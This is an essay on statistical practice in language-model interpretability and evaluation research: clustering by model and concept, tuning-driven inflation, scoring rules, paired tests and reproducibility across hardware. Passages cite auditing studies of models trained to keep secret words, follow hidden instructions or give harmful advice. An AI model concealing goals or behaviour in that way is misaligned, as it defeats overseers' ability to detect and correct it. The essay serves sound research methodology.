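A claim about a training method needs several training seeds, and a claim about language models in general needs several base models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make a claim about language models in general. They tested whether a tool built for one model works in another, using 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One tool was a direction in the activations that makes a model refuse requests. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's, used it to transfer the direction, and measured the transferred direction's effect as a share of the effect of the second model's own direction.

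Eleven models make 110 ordered pairs, but the pairs aren't 110 independent observations. A model that responds weakly to every imported direction lowers the result for all ten pairs in which it is the target. Armstrong and colleagues therefore resampled the models. If a draw contains one model twice and another three times, each pair they form counts six times. The resulting intervals were two to three times as wide as those from resampling pairs, so the 110 pairs gave as much information as roughly 12 to 28 independent pairs would.

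The wider interval can change a conclusion. With a map learned from ordinary questions, a direction for recognizing correct answers recovered 16% of its effect on the ARC science questions, with an interval from −23% to 46%. An interval a third as wide would have excluded zero. Resampling models still gives a narrow interval when the models agree. After relevant prompts were added to the map's training data, the refusal direction recovered 102% of its effect, with an interval from 99% to 106%. The main experiments varied the prompts and data samples across five seeds but did not retrain the 11 models.

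Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the 11 models come from only five families. Two Llama models share much of their design and probably much of their training data, so they may be less independent than a Llama and a Gemma.

How many models a study needs to test depends on how much models differ in the property it measures. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined attention heads that attend to the previous word or word piece, using nine training seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. In nearly every run these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve explained 95% of the variance in their strength over training. Their position in the network varied much more. One run would therefore have given a good estimate of when the heads appear but a poor estimate of where.

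### Too few groups

Cluster methods use the groups in the study to estimate how much groups vary, so they become unreliable when there are few groups. A bootstrap over J groups gives a standard error that is, on average, √((J − 1)/J) times the correct value, which is about 18% too small with three groups. The normal multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval is also too small. If group averages are roughly normal, the multiplier should be 2.78 for five groups and 4.30 for three. With one group, every bootstrap sample is the same, so the interval has zero width.

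*GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, and gives a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% for a nominal 5% test when the groups are 11 to 20 models. The number of models in Armstrong and colleagues' study falls within that range. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* advises treating results from fewer than about five independent models as a description of those models only.

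Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested cluster bootstraps on real results. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, ten from each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. With ten templates, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score 51% of the time, and cluster-bootstrap intervals contained it 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, cluster-bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one.

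Qiu's solution is to estimate the intraclass correlation, ρ, from other data, either earlier results or a pilot with at least 15 sources. The team then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)·ρ). For plain accuracy, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the designs with few sources. A team that can test only ten concepts on Gemma could use a correlation estimated from the 500 concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. For another model, that estimate would be a guess, because the correlation depends on the model as well as the test. The correlation was 0.74 for the mathematics templates and about 0.04 for the code repositories.

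A team can use the same estimate to plan how many templates a test needs. For a 100-problem test, Qiu's method predicted a standard deviation of 3.9 points with 50 templates and 6.4 with 20, so a team aiming for 4 points would need about 50. With 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

### One named model and a fixed list

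Much of this doesn't apply to researchers who claim only that Gemma3-27B detected the 500 concepts on their list at a certain rate. They have tested the whole list and the only model concerned, so they don't need to sample concepts or models. Trott calls such claims "idiographic", meaning they describe an individual case, and contrasts them with "nomothetic" claims about models in general.

The statistics support this reply. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues, who showed that the need for clustered errors depends on how researchers sampled the groups or assigned treatments to them. Correlation within groups isn't enough to require them. If a study draws J concepts at random from a list of N, the variance of its accuracy as an estimate for that list is

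(1 − J/N)·σ_b²/J + σ_w²/(J·m)

When J equals N, the first term disappears, and the standard error for 50 concepts with 20 trials each falls from 4.2 points to 1.2. Qiu's predictions needed the same correction because the tests used a large share of the available templates and repositories. Without it, the predictions had errors of 13% to 35%.

A claim about a single model can also be worth making. If thousands of people use a model, its behaviour matters whether or not other models share it. Lindsey's finding that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes notices an injected concept doesn't depend on a random sample of models.

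For the full set of 500 concepts with 100 trials each, the 95% interval extends about 0.3 points either way for the list itself and about 3 points for concepts of the same kind. The narrower interval applies only to accuracy on the listed concepts. An auditor who wants to know whether Gemma will detect a concept that isn't on the list needs the wider one, and so does a reader who compares two studies with different lists. Even the wider interval treats the list as a random sample, though the researchers assembled it from Lindsey's 50 words and 450 others in 20 categories. Neither interval covers other prompts or another judge.

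## When two reported accuracies can be compared

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Llama 3 8B to notice injected concepts. They report a detection rate of 43.3% in one table and 88% in another. Gemma 2 9B scores 90.8% and 95% in the same two tables. A reader who saw only the first table would conclude that Gemma learns the skill far better than Llama, although the two are fairly close in the second.

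A difference between two accuracies is evidence about the models only if researchers measured both in the same way. These features of the measurement have to match:

| What has to match | What a mismatch does |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints and settings tried | A longer search gives a higher expected peak |
| Trials per setting | Fewer trials give a noisier score, and a more inflated one if it is a peak |
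| Chance level | A guesser scores 20% with five options and 10% with ten |
| Scoring rule | Noticing an injection may be enough, or the model may also have to name the concept |
| Concept list | One list may contain more easy concepts |
| Treatment of controls | A detection rate can rise because the model says "yes" more often to everything |

### One model, several detection rates

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Gemma's detection rate at the default layer and token position appears as a percentage in several tables.

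| Source of the figure | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main results, five seeds | 90.8 ± 0.4 | 0 |
| Comparison of methods for making the vectors | 89 ± 4 | not given |
| Comparison of layers, main text | 95 | not given |
| Comparison of layers, appendix | 91 | not given |
| Comparison of scaled-down versions of the training, at full scale | 95 | not given |
| Comparison of token positions | 84 | 5 |

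According to the appendix, each seed gives the added weights a different starting point and shuffles the training examples differently. The 90.8% is therefore an average over five trained models, so it is evidence about the training recipe. But all five runs used the same test concepts and vectors, so the spread of 0.4 points doesn't include variation from the choice of concepts. If Gemma always detected some concepts and never detected the rest, the standard error for new concepts would be 2.6 points.

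Ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a score of 84% or 95%. Five runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, but the true standard deviation is probably no more than about 1.2 points.

Injection strength is a more plausible explanation for the difference. Gemma detected 56% of injections at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2, so including strength 1 makes the average much lower. The appendix lists strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for the test. If detection stayed at 94% for the two highest, the average over all four would be 84.5%, close to the figure in the token-position table. The main result can't be an average over all four strengths with the same detection rates at strengths 1 and 2, because even perfect detection at strengths 4 and 8 would raise that average only to 87.5%.

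Injection strength could also explain the gap for Llama. A model that detected 88% of injections at the two highest strengths and none at the two lowest would average 44%. This is a guess, since Fonseca Rivera and Africa plot detection against strength only for Gemma. If it is right, the main table averages over strengths for Llama but not for Gemma.

Different concepts probably explain less of the difference between 95% and 84%. Gemma's detection rate ranged from 86.7% for a group of verbs and adjectives to 95.0% for ten everyday nouns. Testing only the nouns could give 95%, but no group scored as low as 84%. The table gives the strength as 4, but the rates may combine several strengths. Gemma named the concept in 78.3% of trials with the 15 abstract words, which is 47 out of 60, so each word probably had four trials. Those could be four replies at strength 4 or one reply at each of the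 four strengths.

None of this explains the false-positive rates, because a control trial has no injected concept and no injection strength. Fonseca Rivera and Africa list 125 of these "clean" trials. With no false positives in 125 independent trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0% to 2.9%. If the true rate were 5%, 125 trials would produce no false positives only about once in 600 attempts. The 5% must therefore come from a different trained model or different prompts. The token-position table gives false-positive rates of 6%, 4% and 5% for the first, middle and last positions, although position can't matter when there is no injection. Either each row has its own trained model, or the three figures are noisy measurements of one rate.

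The 125 clean trials may also contain few distinct inputs. The appendix gives the number as 5 × 25 without explaining the two factors, and the main test question was the most common one in training. The models had been trained to deny an injection when asked that question, so a rate of 0% is weak evidence of how they would answer an unfamiliar one.

The two comparisons of layers also disagree. For injections a quarter of the way through Gemma, the detection rate is 44% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. The caption in the main text describes training and testing at each depth, while the appendix mentions only injecting at each depth, so the appendix may describe one model trained at the default layer. That would explain why the appendix's figure of 91% for the default layer agrees with the main result. It doesn't explain a note in the main text that the early-layer model reports a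 detection whether or not there is an injection, since that would make its detection rate 100% rather than 44%.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't give the strengths, trial counts or number of training runs for most of these comparisons, so the gap between 43.3% and 88% remains unexplained. The gap affects their suggestion that some model families may be less suited to learning this skill, for which they cite Llama's 43% against 95% for Qwen 2.5 32B. If Llama can reach 88% at the same layer, the test conditions may matter as much as the model family.

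Their comparison of trained and untrained models is much safer. In the main table, training raises Gemma's detection rate from 0% to 90.8% and Llama's from 8.1% to 43.3%. They picked the best of four epochs for each trained model using 50 validation concepts, and don't say whether any of these were also test concepts. But even if all 50 were test concepts and the four epochs were equally good, picking the best epoch would have added less than 2 points to Gemma's score.

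### A longer search looks like a better model

Suppose a model identifies an injected concept on 5% of trials at every one of 40 settings. A team tests 50 concepts at each setting and reports the highest accuracy. If the errors are independent, that figure will average 12.6% over repetitions of the study. A second model with the same true rate, tested at one setting fixed in advance, will average 5%, so the first will look about two and a half times as accurate.

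| Settings tried, 50 trials each | Average peak if the true rate is 5% everywhere |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 10.1% |
| 40 | 12.6% |
| 120 | 14.4% |

A team that tests 40 settings after each of three epochs has 120 candidates. If it tests the untrained model at the same 40 settings, luck alone still gives the trained model an advantage of 1.8 points. If it tests the untrained model at only one setting, the advantage is 9.4 points. Hahami and colleagues gave their trained models this kind of advantage by reporting the best of three epochs, but it was far too small to explain their largest gain.

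Subtracting a false-positive rate doesn't remove the inflation that comes from reporting the best setting. Suppose a model says "yes" on 5% of trials whether or not there is an injection, and a team tests 40 combinations of layer and strength with 50 trials each. The peak detection rate averages 12.6%, while the false-positive rate, measured once, averages 5%, so the difference averages 7.6 points even though the model detects nothing. The search inflates only the detection rate, because control trials have no injection and therefore no layer or strength to choose. The team can fix this by running new injected and control trials at the chosen setting, or by repeating the full search with random vectors and comparing the two peaks.

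Giving both models the same search makes the comparison fairer, but the inflation also depends on each model's true rate. With 40 settings and 50 trials per setting, a model with a true rate of 20% at every setting has an average peak of 32.9%. That is 20 points above the average peak of the 5% model, although the true rates differ by 15 points. A model with a true rate of 0% has no inflation, however many settings the team tries.

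Unequal tuning can also favour a rival method. Karvonen and colleagues compared their activation oracles with a method that steers a model and lets an auditor read the results. The task was to work out what harmful advice a model had learned to give. They tuned the steering method's injection strength over about 100 test runs but asked the oracle one fixed question. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5. Because the oracle had less tuning, the tie counts slightly in its favour.

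On another task, an oracle trained on a single dataset identified the user's gender 91% of the time with the best learning rate and 65% of the time with the second best. A team that tried several learning rates for its own method and only one for a rival method could produce a 26-point lead from that difference in tuning alone.

Karvonen and colleagues took some of their baseline scores from another team's paper. On the models with a secret word, their oracle scored 21% and the best earlier interpretability method scored 4%. In a test with hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The 7-point lead is more doubtful than the 17-point lead because a small difference in procedure could produce it.

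*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* avoids this problem by rerunning the earlier methods. On the harmful-advice task, the steering method averaged 3.55 out of 5 and an activation oracle 3.18. Both scores are well above the 2 that Karvonen and colleagues reported, but the rise from 2 to 3.18 isn't evidence of a better oracle, because the two papers used different models. Karvonen and colleagues had mixed ordinary chats into half of their training data, which removed most of the broad misbehaviour that an auditor must notice to score above 2.

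### Detecting, naming and guessing

Changing the scoring rule can change which model comes first. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's main table, Qwen 2.5 32B has the highest detection rate, 95.5% against Gemma's 90.8%, but Gemma names the concept more often, on 78.2% of trials against Qwen's 71.2%. Lindsey's success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 also requires naming the concept, so Gemma's 78.2% is the closer comparison. It is still not a fair one, because Gemma was trained on the task and Opus 4.1 was not.

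The number of replies matters too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses two hit rates, both based on four descriptions of each activation. One is the share of all descriptions that contain the secret word. The other is the share of activations for which at least one of the four contains it. If a single description succeeds with probability p, and p is the same for every activation, the probability that at least one of K independent descriptions succeeds is

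1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each reply independently has a 20% chance of success on every activation, at least one of four replies succeeds 59% of the time. If the verbalizer always succeeds on a fifth of the activations and never on the rest, the hit rate is 20% whether it gets one reply or four. The same conversion therefore won't work for every study. In Kutsyk and Zieliński's average of 66%, a question is a hit if any of five replies reveals the hidden behaviour. The hit rate for single replies could be as low as 19% if every question were equally hard, and lower still for an unlucky sample.

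Allowing several attempts also increases accidental hits. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* checks for these by counting how often descriptions of one model contain the secret words of the others. Descriptions of models with other secrets often contained "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". A high hit rate on the "book" model is therefore weaker evidence than the same hit rate on a model whose word rarely appears in descriptions of other models.

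Question format can change a model's accuracy even when the questions test the same facts. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, such as a person's favourite food. The models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Chance is 50% for a balanced yes-or-no test and close to zero for an open question about food, so comparing the raw scores would have understated the drop.

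Localization tasks have the same problem when the number of sentences differs. A common correction rescales accuracy so that guessing becomes zero and a perfect score stays at one:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The correction for guessing assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Suppose instead that it gets a noisy signal from each sentence and picks the sentence with the strongest one. The signals follow a normal distribution, and an injection raises the average signal for the injected sentence by one standard deviation. The model will be right 49% of the time with five sentences and 34% with ten. After the correction, the scores are 37% and 27%, although the model is equally sensitive in both tests. Researchers who want to compare models should therefore test each with the same number of sentences.

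The false-positive rate also depends on the choice of control. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's study, Gemma's false-positive rate was 0% on clean trials, but it reported an injection for 3 of 50 random vectors (6%) scaled to the size of a concept vector. A study that counts only clean trials will report a lower false-positive rate than one that includes random vectors, even for the same model.

### Testing two checkpoints on the same concepts

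When two checkpoints answer the same questions, concepts that both get right or both get wrong don't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test uses only the concepts on which they disagree. Suppose checkpoints A and B each have one trial on the same 100 concepts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 55 | 5 |
| A wrong | 15 | 25 |

Checkpoint A has an accuracy of 60% and checkpoint B has 70%. They disagree on 20 concepts, and B is right on 15 of those. If the checkpoints were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the same accuracies.

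The two accuracies alone aren't enough to run the test. If A and B had disagreed on 50 concepts, with B right on 30 of them, their accuracies could still have been 60% and 70%, but the p-value would have been 0.20. Readers can run the test if a paper publishes the result of every trial.

McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, so it suits a design with one trial per concept. With twenty trials per concept, a team can calculate the difference in accuracy between A and B for each concept and analyse those differences. Pairing doesn't correct for selection, so if B was the best of ten checkpoints on these 100 concepts, the team should compare A and B on new concepts.

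Papers often make many comparisons at once. Hahami and colleagues trained six variants of each of three models, which allows 18 comparisons with an untrained model. If training had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the 18 would have a p-value below 0.05 in 60% of studies. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects:

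1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure. Only the results before it count as significant.

For p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.30, Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The three smallest p-values are significant under Holm's method, but only 0.004 is under Bonferroni's. The list has to include every comparison the team made, because dropping the failures beforehand would make m, the number of comparisons, too small.

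*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests, with Holm's correction, whether a verbalizer and its partner model still rebuild activations well after someone has fine-tuned the model they were made for. Reconstruction on neutral prompts improved significantly for 38 of 40 fine-tuned Gemma models. On prompts about the secret-word game, it got slightly worse on average, but not significantly for any model. The test used only ten prompts of each kind, so it doesn't rule out a modest loss on the game prompts.

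### The same seed on another machine

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same result on different hardware. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied interventions that change a model's answer by replacing some of its activations. They added hidden units to several language models. These units do nothing on the study's normal prompts, but an intervention can activate them and get the expected answer in a way the model never would by itself. They then measured how well various detectors identified the successes that depended on the hidden units.

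Liu and Chen reran one experiment on GPT-2, a small early language model, with the same code, settings and seed but a different graphics processor. One existing detector's AUROC (another name for AUC) fell by 0.21, from 0.72 to 0.51, which is close to guessing. Their own main detector fell from 0.86 to 0.76. If the interventions were independent, the change of 0.21 would be about five standard errors, too large to be explained by the limited number of test cases.

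The change arose because the experiment trains some of its interventions, and small numerical differences between processors altered the results of that training. On the original machine, 1,024 interventions succeeded, 246 of them because of the hidden units. On the other machine, 853 succeeded, 66 of them because of the hidden units. The detectors were therefore tested on different cases. Scores for a related task that covered all interventions, including failures, changed by at most 0.05.

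Even when detectors were compared on the same processor, the gap between them could depend on which processor it was. Liu and Chen's detector beat the older ones on both processors, but two older detectors that scored 0.73 and 0.72 on the first were 0.12 apart on the second. Liu and Chen therefore draw conclusions only from averages over many configurations.

This was one rerun of one configuration. Hardware probably matters less in a concept-injection test that reads a probability from a fixed model, because the test involves no training. Written replies are more sensitive to hardware, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word and then everything after it. A team can avoid this source of error by rerunning a baseline on its own machine instead of copying a published score.

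### What happened to claimed gains in mathematical reasoning

Together, these differences can matter a lot in research on mathematical reasoning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, collected the procedures behind published scores for 21 open models. Developers had used at least seven evaluation programs, averaged between 1 and 64 answers per question, and allowed answers of between 3,000 and about 33,000 tokens. The popular AIME'24 test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

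Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls answer sampling. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because a score based on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Either way, a single run could easily hide a real gain of several points or produce a false one. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15%, and running the same model on five computing clusters moved them by up to 8%.

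Hochlehnert and colleagues retested recent models under one standard procedure. Several teams had trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning. Their improvements on AIME'24 fell within the range of scores that the starting model produced across seeds. An average over many runs can reveal a real improvement smaller than the spread of single runs, so this overlap doesn't prove that the gains were zero. But Hochlehnert and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on such models gave little or no statistically significant gain.

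Other gains held up. Reinforcement learning helped models that had not already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, though the results were often worse than those of ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Training on example solutions consistently improved results across tests. Models trained with reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the newer AIME'25, which suggests that some developers had tuned their methods to the older questions.

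Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests, which is sound advice. They also recommend comparing models at the temperature that works best for each. This is fair to models that need different settings, but it reintroduces the winner's curse if the same questions are used to choose the temperatures and to compare the models. With ten runs per temperature and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, picking the best of 11 equally good temperatures would inflate a model's reported accuracy by about 2.5 points.

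Tests of activation verbalizers can be just as coarse. In a test on 20 models that each keep one secret word, recovering one more word adds 5 points. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tracks progress during training on seven such models and two seeds. At some token positions, the verbalizer found a model's word for nearly every prompt or for almost none, so a switch between the two for one model under one seed moved the average by about 7 points.
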